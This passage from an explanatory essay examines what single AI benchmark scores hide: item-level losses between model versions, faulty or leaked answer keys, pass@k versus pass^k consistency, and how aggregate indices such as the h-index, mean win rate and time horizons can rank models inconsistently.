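On IFBench, for example, GPT-5.5 did reliably better than GPT-5.4 on 34 prompts and reliably worse on 25. Xu and Wu also compared GPT-5.4 directly with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave nine comparisons in all. Accuracy rose in six of them, and in those six the newer model did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of items. When they shuffled the results between the two models 1,000 times per comparison, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes, so chance can't explain the losses.

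These percentages are probably higher than on a typical benchmark. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many items that the models sometimes solve and sometimes fail, because an item that every model always solves can't reveal a change. In their screening, only 2 of 30 questions from the widely used MMLU-Pro met this criterion, compared with 21 of 30 from Omni-MATH hard. Even when an item is reliably worse, the model may still solve it most of the time, for instance if the success rate has dropped from 95% to 70%.

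Even so, the losses matter to a company whose software relies on the old model for specific jobs. The company may have to switch, because vendors retire models on a published schedule, and it can't easily predict which jobs will suffer. Sheng and Lu tested whether the new model mainly loses items that the old one barely managed, using the old model's confidence in its answers across five updates of small open models. For a random pair of MMLU-Pro questions, one lost and one kept, the old model had been less confident about the lost one 74% to 84% of the time. On the programming tasks of HumanEval, the figure was between 44% and 64%, not much better than chance, although each update had only 10 to 17 lost tasks to test.

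Models from different companies can differ by more. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of expert-written software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have statistically indistinguishable average scores. But the correlation between their scores on individual tasks is only 0.42, and their scores differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. A team with access to both models could gain from using each where it is stronger, but would have no reason to try this if it saw only the averages.

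### The answer key

Adler and colleagues complained that nobody knows exactly what a citation means, since people also cite papers to criticise them. A right answer has a clearer meaning, provided the answer key and the marking rule are sound. Part of the IFBench loss in the table above comes from the marking rule. IFBench has a strict version, which Xu and Wu used for their main results, and a loose one that allows small deviations in format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under the strict rule but only 0.04 points below under the loose one. Whether the upgrade made things worse depends on whether the customer's software can handle those deviations.

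The answer key can also be wrong. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones, and found incorrect reference answers and duplicate answer options among them. For programming tasks, the key is usually a set of automatic tests, which can reject a good solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of a coding benchmark, identified 39 defective tasks only by examining the failures of strong AI agents, after direct checks of the tasks had missed them. On the correctly graded tasks, the best systems fail less than 1% of the time. When real failures are this rare, even a few faulty tasks can outnumber them, and the order of the top models may depend mostly on mistakes in the key.

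Faulty tests can also raise a model's score. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes a 2024 re-analysis of the original SWE-bench, where models fix real software bugs. Some tasks gave away the solution, and others had tests too weak to catch a wrong one. When the researchers corrected for both faults, one agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4%. A single faulty item can change a score by at most 1/N, but these two faults affected many items and accounted for about two thirds of the agent's apparent successes.

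An answer key can leak into a model's training data, letting the model recall answers instead of working them out. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with items copied from a popular tutorial site. Models trained on that site rank highest every time. Repeating the trials doesn't expose the problem, because memorised answers are as consistent as reasoned ones. In a paired comparison, a wrong answer in the key often affects both models alike, but a leak may help only one.

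Unlike a benchmark, a citation record has no answer key to leak. People manipulate cita­tion records in other ways, and according to *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026), they do so on a large scale. But a manipulated record still consists of real citations, and an assessor can look up who made them. In benchmark results, a correct answer to a leaked item looks the same as an honest success, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to check for leaks.

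### What the items stand for

A publication list is a more or less complete record of what a scientist has published, and the papers matter in their own right. Hardly anyone cares whether a model can answer a particular benchmark question. The question is there to represent similar ones, and usually some general ability such as reasoning or programming.

Stanford AIMS Lab separates two steps in this inference. The first goes from the items to more items of the same kind, and a larger benchmark makes it safer. The second goes from items of that kind to the ability in the benchmark's name, and adding more of them doesn't help. A "reasoning" benchmark that contains only arithmetic word problems could measure arithmetic very precisely and still be a poor guide to logical or causal reasoning. Adler and colleagues made a similar objection to the impact factor, because its users have no independent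 definition of a better journal and assume that the one with the higher impact factor is better. A test-maker can at least define the ability first and then choose items to fit, although *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* says that many leave the definition vague.

Treating items as a sample also gives the best argument for a single number. If the items are interchangeable draws from the tasks a user will face, it doesn't matter which ones the model failed. The user will meet new tasks, and the average is the natural estimate of the share the model will solve. The same argument would be odd for a scientist's papers, because a landmark paper isn't interchangeable with a minor one.

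How far the argument holds depends on whether gains and losses are spread evenly across the items, and in Cacioli's test of Llama they weren't. The 2,000 questions were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama 3.1 improved on more questions than it got worse on in law, psychology and economics, but in physics it improved on only about two for every three that got worse. The 1.6-point gain fairly summarizes the upgrade for someone who asks about all four subjects equally, but a physics teacher might do better to keep the old model.

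## What can one accuracy figure hide inside a single benchmark?

Suppose two models both score 60% on a benchmark of 100 items. One, Steady, has a 60% chance of solving each item. The other, Split, always solves the same 60 items and never solves the remaining 40.

The difference appears when each model gets several attempts at an item. With five attempts, Steady has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of failing every time, so it succeeds at least once about 99% of the time. It succeeds on all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Extra attempts don't change Split's results.

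| | Steady | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 (at least one of five trials succeeds) | 99% | 60% |
| pass^5 (all five trials succeed) | 8% | 60% |

If pᵢ is the success rate on item i and the trials are independent, the general formulas are

pass@k = average over items of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

pass^k = average over items of pᵢ^k

With a single trial, both equal accuracy. Which one matters depends on the job. A programmer who can run automatic tests on five attempted bug fixes needs only one that works, so pass@5 is the relevant figure and Steady is the better choice. A company that wants an agent to process the same kind of invoice every night without supervision cares about pass^k, and would prefer Split if its invoices are among the items Split can do.

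Steady and Split are also the two extremes. A model with 60% accuracy must have a pass^5 between 8% and 60% and a pass@5 between 60% and 99%. The range is narrower for highly accurate models. At 98% accuracy, pass^5 must be between 90% and 98%. But the range widens as the number of trials grows, and a model with a 98% chance of success on every item would succeed in 100 trials in a row only 13% of the time.

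Evaluators estimate pass@k and pass^k by counting groups of k trials. Model B in the first section's table had 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 successes in four trials per item. Four trials make six possible pairs. Both trials succeed in three of the six pairs on an item with three successes, but in only one pair on an item with two. Averaging over the five items gives a pass^2 of 30%. Counting the pairs with at least one success instead gives a pass@2 of 90%. Model A, with the same accuracy, scores 60% on both.

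### One model, four runs

A real model probably falls somewhere between Steady and Split, and repeated runs show where. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 200 multiple-choice questions about the chemistry of water and minerals. To answer each question, an agent has to write an input file for a simulator called PHREEQC, run the simulator and find the right quantity in the output. The simulator always returns the same output for the same input, so any variation between runs comes from the agent.

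In four runs of the whole benchmark, GPT-5.1 got 118 of the 200 items right at least once and wrong at least once, even though its accuracy seemed fairly stable, ranging from 48% to 55.5%. The table compares these results with what Steady and Split would look like at 50% accuracy.

| Runs in which the answer was right | GPT-5.1 (items) | Same 50% chance on every item | Always the same half |
|---|---|---|---|
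| 0 | 40 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 44 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 12.5 | 100 |

GPT-5.1 solved 80% of the items at least once and 21% every time. A model like Steady would have solved 94% at least once and 6% every time, and a model like Split would have solved 50% on both measures. GPT-5.1 is therefore about a third of the way from Steady to Split.

Some of this instability comes from guessing. Each question has four options, so a model with no idea of the answer still gets it right in about one run out of four. But four runs are too few to show that a model reliably answers a question correctly, because a model with an 80% success rate on a question has a 41% chance of getting it right all four times. GPT-5.1's overall accuracy varied the most of the five models that Zhang and colleagues reran, and it is the only one for which they published question-by-question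 results.

The breakdown by output length gives a developer something to work on. When the simulator's output was short (up to 10,000 characters), 47% of items changed between runs. For outputs of 20,000 to 50,000 characters, which the agent has to search section by section, the figure was 74%.

Guessing also complicates Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a model loses some of its existing abilities when it is given tools. With access to the simulator, GPT-5.1 solved 62 items that it had missed without it, but missed 32 that it had solved. Without the simulator, GPT-5.1 got only 39% right, which is what a model would score if it knew 19% of the answers and guessed the rest. In that case, about half of its 78 correct answers were lucky guesses, and it would have lost many of them in any second run. The evidence is better for Claude Opus 4.6, but it lost only 14 items while gaining 97, so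 the losses don't matter much.

### Consistency near the top of the scale

An accuracy figure close to 100% can hide less, but users also expect more of a model that scores that high. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that most people can do, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families of four close variations, and each model tried every task six times. The last column below gives the strictest measure, the probability that a model solves all four tasks in a family four times each, or 16 successes in all.

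| Model | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Whole family, 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is almost a pure case of Split. Its first three figures are nearly the same, so it solves nearly every prompt every time and fails the same 2% or so, about 11 prompts, on every try. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less consistent. Given its accuracy, its pass^4 could have ranged from 22% to 69%, and it was 53%.

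The paper's best-known result is that the five leading models have an accuracy of 96% to 98% but average only 85.8% on the strictest measure. Most of the drop comes from grouping the prompts into families of four. If a model always fails the same 2% of prompts, and each is in a different family, it fails 8% of the families despite being consistent on every prompt. Inconsistency across repeated trials of a single prompt accounts for little of the drop, since the same five models have a pass^4 of 94% to 98%.

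This also weakens the argument that leading models are able to do these tasks, just not reliably. Kelly and colleagues base that argument on their finding that nearly every model solved at least one prompt in nearly every family. But a model that always solves three prompts in a family and never solves the fourth would also pass that test. By their count, prompts that a model failed in all six trials account for about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure, averaged across models.

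The strict measure also magnifies differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in accuracy and 29.4 points behind in the last column. The larger gap matters to someone who needs 16 successes in a row, while someone who asks one question at a time will notice only the smaller one.

These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the benchmark's makers kept only prompts that at least one of their test models had failed. People aren't fully consistent on these prompts either. Four people tried the original prompt of each family without a calculator and were right 91% of the time. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 prompts, or 63%, even though the makers had already removed every prompt that fewer than three of the four could solve. The drop from 91% to 63% shows how quickly a small error rate adds up for people too, although pass^4 repeats the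 trial with the same model, whereas this test used four different people.

Accuracy can also hide what has improved. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, which lets it work for longer before it answers, its accuracy rose by 4.7 points, from 90.9% to 95.6%. Its pass@4, the chance of solving a prompt at least once in four tries, rose by only 1.4 points, but its pass^4, the chance of solving it all four times, rose by 9.4. The extra effort helped it solve few new prompts and mostly made it more reliable on those it could already solve some of the time.

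### Many attempts and a few stubborn problems

With enough attempts, a model should solve any problem on which it has some chance of success. If its success rate is 10%, each attempt multiplies the probability that the problem is still unsolved by 0.9. That probability falls exponentially, to 35% after 10 attempts and about 0.003% after 100.

Researchers who gave models many attempts at whole sets of problems found much slower progress. The average failure rate followed a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts divided the remaining failures by roughly the same number. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained how the average can fall this slowly when the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

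In the simplest case, the success rates of a benchmark's problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of failing all k attempts at a problem, averaged over the problems, is then 1/(k + 1). The table compares this with a single problem that has a 50% success rate.

| Attempts | Average failure on the benchmark | Failure on the single problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.2% |
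| 99 | 1% | practically 0 |

Nearly all the failures that remain after many attempts come from problems with tiny success rates. After 99 attempts, the hardest 2% of the problems account for 87% of the remaining failures. The average then depends mostly on a few very hard problems, much as a journal's impact factor can depend on a few highly cited papers.

How fast the average falls therefore depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this as a theorem. Let f(p) be the density of problems at success rate p, meaning how thickly the problems are packed around that rate, and let C and b be positive constants. Then

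if f(p) ≈ C × p^(b − 1) for p close to 0, then −log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b) for large k

If the density near zero follows a power law with exponent b − 1, the average follows a power law in the number of attempts with exponent −b. The left side of the second formula nearly equals the average failure rate when failures are rare (for a pass@k of 99%, it is 0.01005, and the failure rate is 0.01). Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and Γ(b) is a constant here.

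The main step of the proof starts from the probability of k failures, (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−kp) for small p. Multiplying this by C × p^(b − 1) and adding up over all values of p gives C × Γ(b) × k^(−b). In the evenly spread benchmark, C and b are both 1, so the formula gives 1/k, close to the exact 1/(k + 1).

The theorem also works in reverse: under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law, the success rates near zero must have this shape. A smaller b means more problems have success rates near zero and progress is slower. When b is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the remaining failures. When b is 0.5, halving them takes four times as many attempts.

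To see whether real success rates look like this, Schaeffer and colleagues used an earlier team's results for the small, open Pythia models on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. On each problem, failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over all 128 followed a power law. The success rates on a single attempt clustered near zero, as required, and the exponents calculated from them closely matched those fitted directly to the average.

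But the power law can't continue forever on a fixed set of problems. If every problem has some chance of success, the hardest one eventually accounts for almost all the remaining failures, and from then on the average falls exponentially too. If the model has no chance on some problems, as with Split, the average stops falling. A finite number of attempts can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one, so any forecast for a million attempts depends on an assumption about problems the model has never solved.

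Accuracy on a single attempt reveals little about any of this. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving every problem, and another has a 10% chance on a tenth of them and no chance on the rest. Both have an accuracy of 1%, but after 100 attempts the first has solved 63% of the problems and the second 10%. The same arithmetic applies to rare harmful behaviour, where even one success in many attempts may be too many. The spread of success rates is also useful for forecasting. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error when they used the spread instead of fitting a line to the average.

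### Differences between kinds of question

The items that are hard for a model often have something in common. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 93% on the strictest measure for item families about mathematics and following step-by-step procedures, but only 48% for those about recognising things in images. A user with no images to process would find it far more dependable than they would expect from its overall score of 69%.

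De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) provide a larger example in *DiagnosticIQ*, a benchmark they built from 118 rules that engineers use to maintain equipment such as chillers and boilers. Each rule connects a pattern of sensor readings to the faults a technician should check for. A program turned the rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. In 5,180 of these, about 44 per rule, the model has to pick the most relevant fault or action. De Silva and colleagues calculated the accuracy of 30 models on each rule separately.

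If a model with 75% accuracy found all the rules equally hard, its accuracy would still vary from rule to rule by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The actual standard deviation averaged 22 points. A typical model therefore does very well on some rules and badly on others, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it does on most of them.

De Silva and colleagues go further and call the distribution "sharply bimodal", meaning it has a peak at each end. Their numbers don't support this for most models. On average, 18.8% of the rules had an accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%, while 31.2% were between 40% and 60%. The two ends together cover a fifth of the scale, as does the middle range, so the middle was more crowded. A standard measure of bimodality averaged 0.439, below the usual threshold of 0.555. In the charts, rule accuracies cluster near the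 top for strong models and near the bottom for weak ones, so a typical model has a wide spread with at most one peak.

They take the spread as a sign that models recognise the general shape of a rule instead of working through its conditions. Their evidence is that models score 90% or more on typically about ten times as many rules as they would if all rules were equally hard. But this would also happen if some rules were simply easier than others, as item response models, a standard tool in educational testing, assume of test questions. A separate experiment is more convincing. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in the conditions, so that "above 80 degrees" became "below 80 degrees", and added the option "None of the above". Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the original questions, still chose the old answer 63% of the time.

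The clustering also means that the 5,180 questions contain less information than 5,180 unrelated questions would. If a model does well on one question about a rule, it will probably do well on the others. When De Silva and colleagues treated each rule as a single observation, the margins of error became 3.2 times as wide. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the benchmark is about as informative as 500 unrelated questions. The paper also gives a much lower figure, about 130, but this assumes a correlation of 0.90 between questions from the same rule. That would require almost every rule to have an accuracy near 0% or 100%, and most are far from both. Even without that assumption, the rule-by-rule margins are too wide to separate the top models.

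The engineers estimated that some rules save more money than others, so which rules a model gets wrong can matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers were worth more.

DiagnosticIQ comes with its questions already grouped, but many benchmarks don't. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) developed a way to find groups automatically and applied it to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families. Their method puts two questions in the same group if a model makes similar predictions about the words of the answer. Harmony, a number between 0 and 1, then summarises how evenly the model performs across the groups.

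Some benchmarks were much more even than others. Biology dominates ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so a model that is good at biology can score high despite weak physics or geography. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy hardly changed on the more even benchmarks but shifted significantly on the less even ones. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because they removed up to half of the questions from the least even benchmarks and as few as 5% from the most even ones. They also followed two OLMo 2 models through training. After an early dip, Harmony rose steadily while accuracy barely improved, which suggests that the models were becoming more balanced in a way that accuracy didn't reflect.

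Harmony has blind spots of its own, however. To calculate it, each group gets a weight

weight = (group's share of the questions) × exp(−((group's accuracy − overall accuracy) / b)²)

where b depends on how widely the groups' accuracies typically vary. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1, and Harmony is their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its maximum possible value. Three groups of equal size with accuracies of 90%, 90% and 30% get a Harmony of 0.63, because the weak group is furthest from the average and its weight almost disappears.

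Harmony doesn't capture the gap in the example that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use to introduce the problem. In it, a model scores 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, on equal numbers of questions. Both groups are 20 points from the average of 70%, so they get equal weights, and Harmony is a perfect 1. A model with the same accuracy in two groups gets only 0.72 if one group has 80% of the questions, even though the average describes both groups exactly. Reporting the two accuracies would show readers the gap at once.

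## Can an aggregate score rank models inconsistently, as the h-index ranks scientists?

Suppose two scientists write two papers together. Both gain the same publications and citations, so an index of overall impact should leave their order unchanged. *The inconsistency of the h-index* (Waltman and van Eck, 2011) shows with a small example that the h-index can reverse it.

Scientist X has five papers with 5 citations each and two with 2, which gives an h of 5. Scientist Y has four papers with 6 citations each and three with 3, which gives an h of 4. They then write two papers together, and each gets 8 citations. X's h stays at 5, because an h of 6 requires six papers with at least 6 citations and X has only the two new ones. Y now has six such papers, so Y's h rises to 6.

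Y's four best papers had 6 citations each, two more than an h of 4 requires. Those extra citations had no effect on Y's h until the new papers arrived. X's best papers had no extra citations, so the same two new papers raised Y's h by two and left X's unchanged. How much a paper adds to h therefore depends on the rest of the author's record.

Waltman and van Eck give two more examples. In the first, both scientists work for another five years at the same rate and with the same success, so they double their records. X starts with nine papers with 12 citations each and three with 4 each, and Y starts with seven papers with 15 citations each and three with 5 each. In the second, each scientist forms a research group with a colleague who has an identical record. X and X's colleague each have seven papers with 9 citations per paper, while Y and Y's colleague each have six papers with 10 citations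 per paper.

| What happens | X before | Y before | X after | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain the same two papers | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Both double their records | 9 | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Both join a colleague with the same record | 7 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

These records are invented, and Waltman and van Eck didn't measure how often real rankings reverse. Brito and Rodríguez Navarro (2020), in *The inconsistency of h-index*, calculated h for simulated records with more realistic citation distributions. When the number of papers doubles from 100 to 200, h rises from 29 to 41 in the most highly cited record, from 20 to 28 in a middling one and from 10 to 13 in the weakest. The order doesn't change because the three records are far apart. Reversals are mainly a risk when two records have a similar h but different citation distributions, which is common enough among people who apply for the same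 job.

### Indices that add up separate scores

An index avoids all three reversals if it gives each paper a score that depends only on that paper's citations, and then adds up the scores. Bibliometricians call this a scoring rule. For papers with c₁, c₂, …, cₙ citations, it is

f(c₁) + f(c₂) + … + f(cₙ)

where f is a function that never falls as citations rise. If f(c) = c, the index is total citations. If f(c) = 1 for every paper, it is the number of papers. If f(c) is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, the index counts highly cited papers.

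This works because two joint papers with 8 citations each add 2 × f(8) to both authors' sums, so the gap between them stays the same. Doubling both records doubles both sums, so their order doesn't change. And if X₁ has a larger sum than Y₁, and X₂ a larger sum than Y₂, then X₁ and X₂ together have a larger sum than Y₁ and Y₂ together.

In 2009, Thierry Marchant proved the harder converse, that almost every index that isn't a scoring rule is inconsistent in some such way. The exceptions are complicated, and Waltman and van Eck think they have little practical use. The many variants of h therefore share the fault, as do some indices that look quite different, such as the total citations of a scientist's five best papers. If X has five papers with 10 citations each and Y has one with 45 and four with 1 each, X leads by 50 to 49. If they then write two papers together that get 10 citations each,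 X stays at 50 but Y rises to 67, because the new papers replace two of Y's papers with 1 citation.

Waltman and van Eck suggest counting highly cited papers instead, since this is about as simple as h and also gives no extra weight to extreme hits or long lists of uncited papers. Hirsch had rejected that option because the citation threshold is arbitrary. Waltman and van Eck reply that h is arbitrary too, though less obviously. Hirsch could equally have required h papers with at least 2h citations each, or at least h/2, and either choice would have ranked scientists differently.

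The economist Glenn Ellison pointed out that the moving threshold has an advantage because it adapts to the researchers being compared. For young researchers, h depends on whether they have a few papers with some impact, and for senior researchers, it ignores minor papers. Waltman and van Eck agree but consider the advantage small, because they think citation statistics are of limited value for young scientists.

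They also limit their criticism to indices of overall impact, and see nothing wrong when an average reverses a ranking. Suppose Journal X has five papers with 6 citations each and Journal Y has twenty with 5 each. If both then publish five papers that nobody cites, X's average drops from 6 to 3 and Y's from 5 to 4. The ranking reverses because the uncited papers are now half of X's papers but only a fifth of Y's, and an average ought to reflect that.

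### The same numbers as benchmark results

The joint-papers example can be applied to AI by treating papers as test items and citations as successes in ten trials. An h-type index would then be the largest number h such that a model succeeds at least h times on each of h items. Model X succeeds five times on each of five items and twice on each of two others. Model Y succeeds six times on each of four items and three times on each of three others. The evaluator then adds two easier items, and both models succeed eight times on each.

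| Index | X, seven items | Y, seven items | X, nine items | Y, nine items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-type index | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 41% | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| pass@2 | 66% | 72% | 73% | 78% |
| pass^2 | 17% | 22% | 27% | 31% |
| Items with at least five successes | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The h-type index reverses the models' ranking, as it did for the scientists. Evaluators have little reason to use it anyway, because it can't exceed the number of trials per item. With ten trials per item, every model that solves at least ten items every time would get the maximum score of 10, even on a benchmark of a thousand items.

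None of the other measures in the table reverses the order, because on a fixed set of items they are all scoring rules. For accuracy, an item's score is the share of trials that succeed. For pass@2, it is the share of pairs of trials with at least one success, and for pass^2, it is the share of pairs with two successes. Each score depends only on the model's successes on that item, and the same is true of pass@k and pass^k for larger k. The evaluator adds up these scores and divides by the number of items. This division made the journals change places, but it can't change the order of models on a benchmark when they all have the same number of items. The order could reverse as it did for the journals if an evaluator dropped crashed trials and so averaged different models over different items.

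Consistency doesn't determine which scoring rule to use, because rules that are each consistent can rank the models differently. In the table, Y leads on accuracy, pass@2 and pass^2, but X leads on the number of items with at least five successes, both before and after the addition. If the evaluator requires six successes instead of five, Y leads by 4 to 0 before the addition and 6 to 2 after it.

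Pass@2 and pass^2 disagree because they reward improvement at different success rates. With ten trials per item, going from no successes to one raises the item's pass@2 from 0% to 20% but leaves its pass^2 at 0%. Going from nine successes to ten raises pass^2 from 80% to 100%, while pass@2 was already at 100%. Waltman and van Eck faced the same choice with citations. They mention the square root and the logarithm as score functions that would reduce the effect of very highly cited papers, but don't recommend one function as the best.

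The choice of rule can matter a lot on real leaderboards. *Position* (2026), a paper about what evaluation scores justify, ranked 54 models on ten sets of tests, first by their mean score and then by their weakest result. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order, but no model was in the top five of both. On a smaller leaderboard of 22 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th by the mean to 12th by the weakest result, because it scored only 0.28 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Ranking by the weakest result isn't a scoring rule, since it doesn't add anything up, but it is only mildly inconsistent, because if two models get the same new result, the leader can end up in a tie but can't fall behind.

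### When a third model changes the order

The leaderboards in that comparison belong to HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. The benchmarks measure success in different ways, which makes their scores hard to average, so HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of other models it beats, and its mean win rate is the average across all benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) notes that this is a form of the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

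Mean win rate isn't a scoring rule in Marchant's sense, because a model's score on one benchmark depends on how other models did. Suppose Model A beats Model B on three of five benchmarks, and B beats A on the other two. With no other models, A's mean win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Then someone adds Model C, which comes last on the three benchmarks that A wins, and between B and A on the two that B wins.

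| | Win rate on benchmarks 1–3 | Win rate on benchmarks 4–5 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

B is now ahead by 0.7 to 0.6, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on three of the five benchmarks. B moved ahead because it beats C on all five, while A beats C on only three.

This differs from the fault of the h-index. As long as the set of models stays the same, mean win rate is a sum of separate benchmark scores, so a new benchmark on which A and B do equally well can't reverse their order. Equal additions to two scientists' records can reverse their h-index ranking, but nobody's h changes when another scientist joins the department. Mean win rate can also be manipulated in a way that h can't. In the example, C comes directly below B on every benchmark, as a slightly weaker version of B might, so B's developer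 could take first place by submitting such a version.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, said that no single way of combining the results could suit everyone's preferences and circumstances. In 2025 a newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, switched from mean win rate to mean score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) says its makers switched because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and can change with tiny differences in score.

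But Gordienko and colleagues also found an advantage of mean win rate. They calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to reach first place, assuming that training on a task always led to a perfect score on it. Among 22 models tested on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a typical model would need 16 subjects under the mean score and 44.5 under mean win rate. Among 4,507 models tested on 24 reasoning tasks, it would need 13 tasks under the mean score and 22 under mean win rate. Under the mean score, a developer can pick the hardest tasks, where a perfect score adds the most points. Under mean win rate, a model can gain no more than first place on any task, however large its lead. The calculation holds the set of rival models fixed, so it doesn't cover the trick of adding a Model C.

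Another option is to compare models two at a time and count the benchmarks that each wins. A then beats B by three to two whether or not C takes part. This method can produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, in which case there is no ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found no such problem at the top of either leaderboard, since on each one model beat every other.

Researchers still use rankings of this kind where no common scale exists. In *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six vision models on 12 tasks, with measures ranging from errors in estimated distance to picture quality. They ordered the models by average rank, which gives the same order as mean win rate when there are no ties. They also ranked a naive baseline that copies an example image, and including it could in principle affect which of two real models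 ranks higher.

*ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) reports a direct test of Waltman and van Eck's research-group example on AI results. The test randomly split benchmarks into halves, found pairs of models that ranked in the same order in both halves, and checked whether that order survived when the halves were recombined. It always did under two of the three ranking methods. Under Elo, the rating system from chess, it survived in only 83% to 97% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Elo updates the ratings after each comparison, so the result depends on which comparisons come first, which probably explains many of the reversals. Mean accuracy on a fixed set of items would preserve the order in every pair, because a model with a higher mean in both halves must also have a higher mean overall.

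### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The time horizon, one of the best-known single numbers in AI, isn't a scoring rule either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and tests models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for a success rate of 80%, so it is shorter.

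To find these points, METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is again an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Two models with different slopes can therefore swap ranks when the success threshold changes. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.5, and another has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1. Their 80% horizons are 4 × 1/16 hours, or 15 minutes, and 2 × 1/4 hours, or 30 minutes. The first model's horizon is twice as long as the second's at 50% but half as long at 80%. Both models succeed two thirds of the time on one-hour tasks. The second is better on shorter tasks and the first on longer ones, so neither ranking is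 wrong. Brito and Rodríguez Navarro point out that citation thresholds can have the same effect, since one institution can have more papers than another above a low threshold and fewer above a high one.

In 2025, the top-ranked model depended on the success rate used. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that Grok 4 had held the previous record for the 50% horizon, with 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. But o3 and Claude Opus 4 had shared the record for the 80% horizon, with 20 minutes. The margins of error were far wider than these gaps. METR's later figures give a 95% interval of 48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4's 50% horizon and 48 to 165 for o3's, so the models may not have differed at either success rate.

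A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 originally had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Succeeding at more tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon, whereas more citations can never lower a scientist's h. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A model with a horizon of 10 hours would therefore rank below Opus 4.6 with its real results but above Opus 4.6 with the improved ones.

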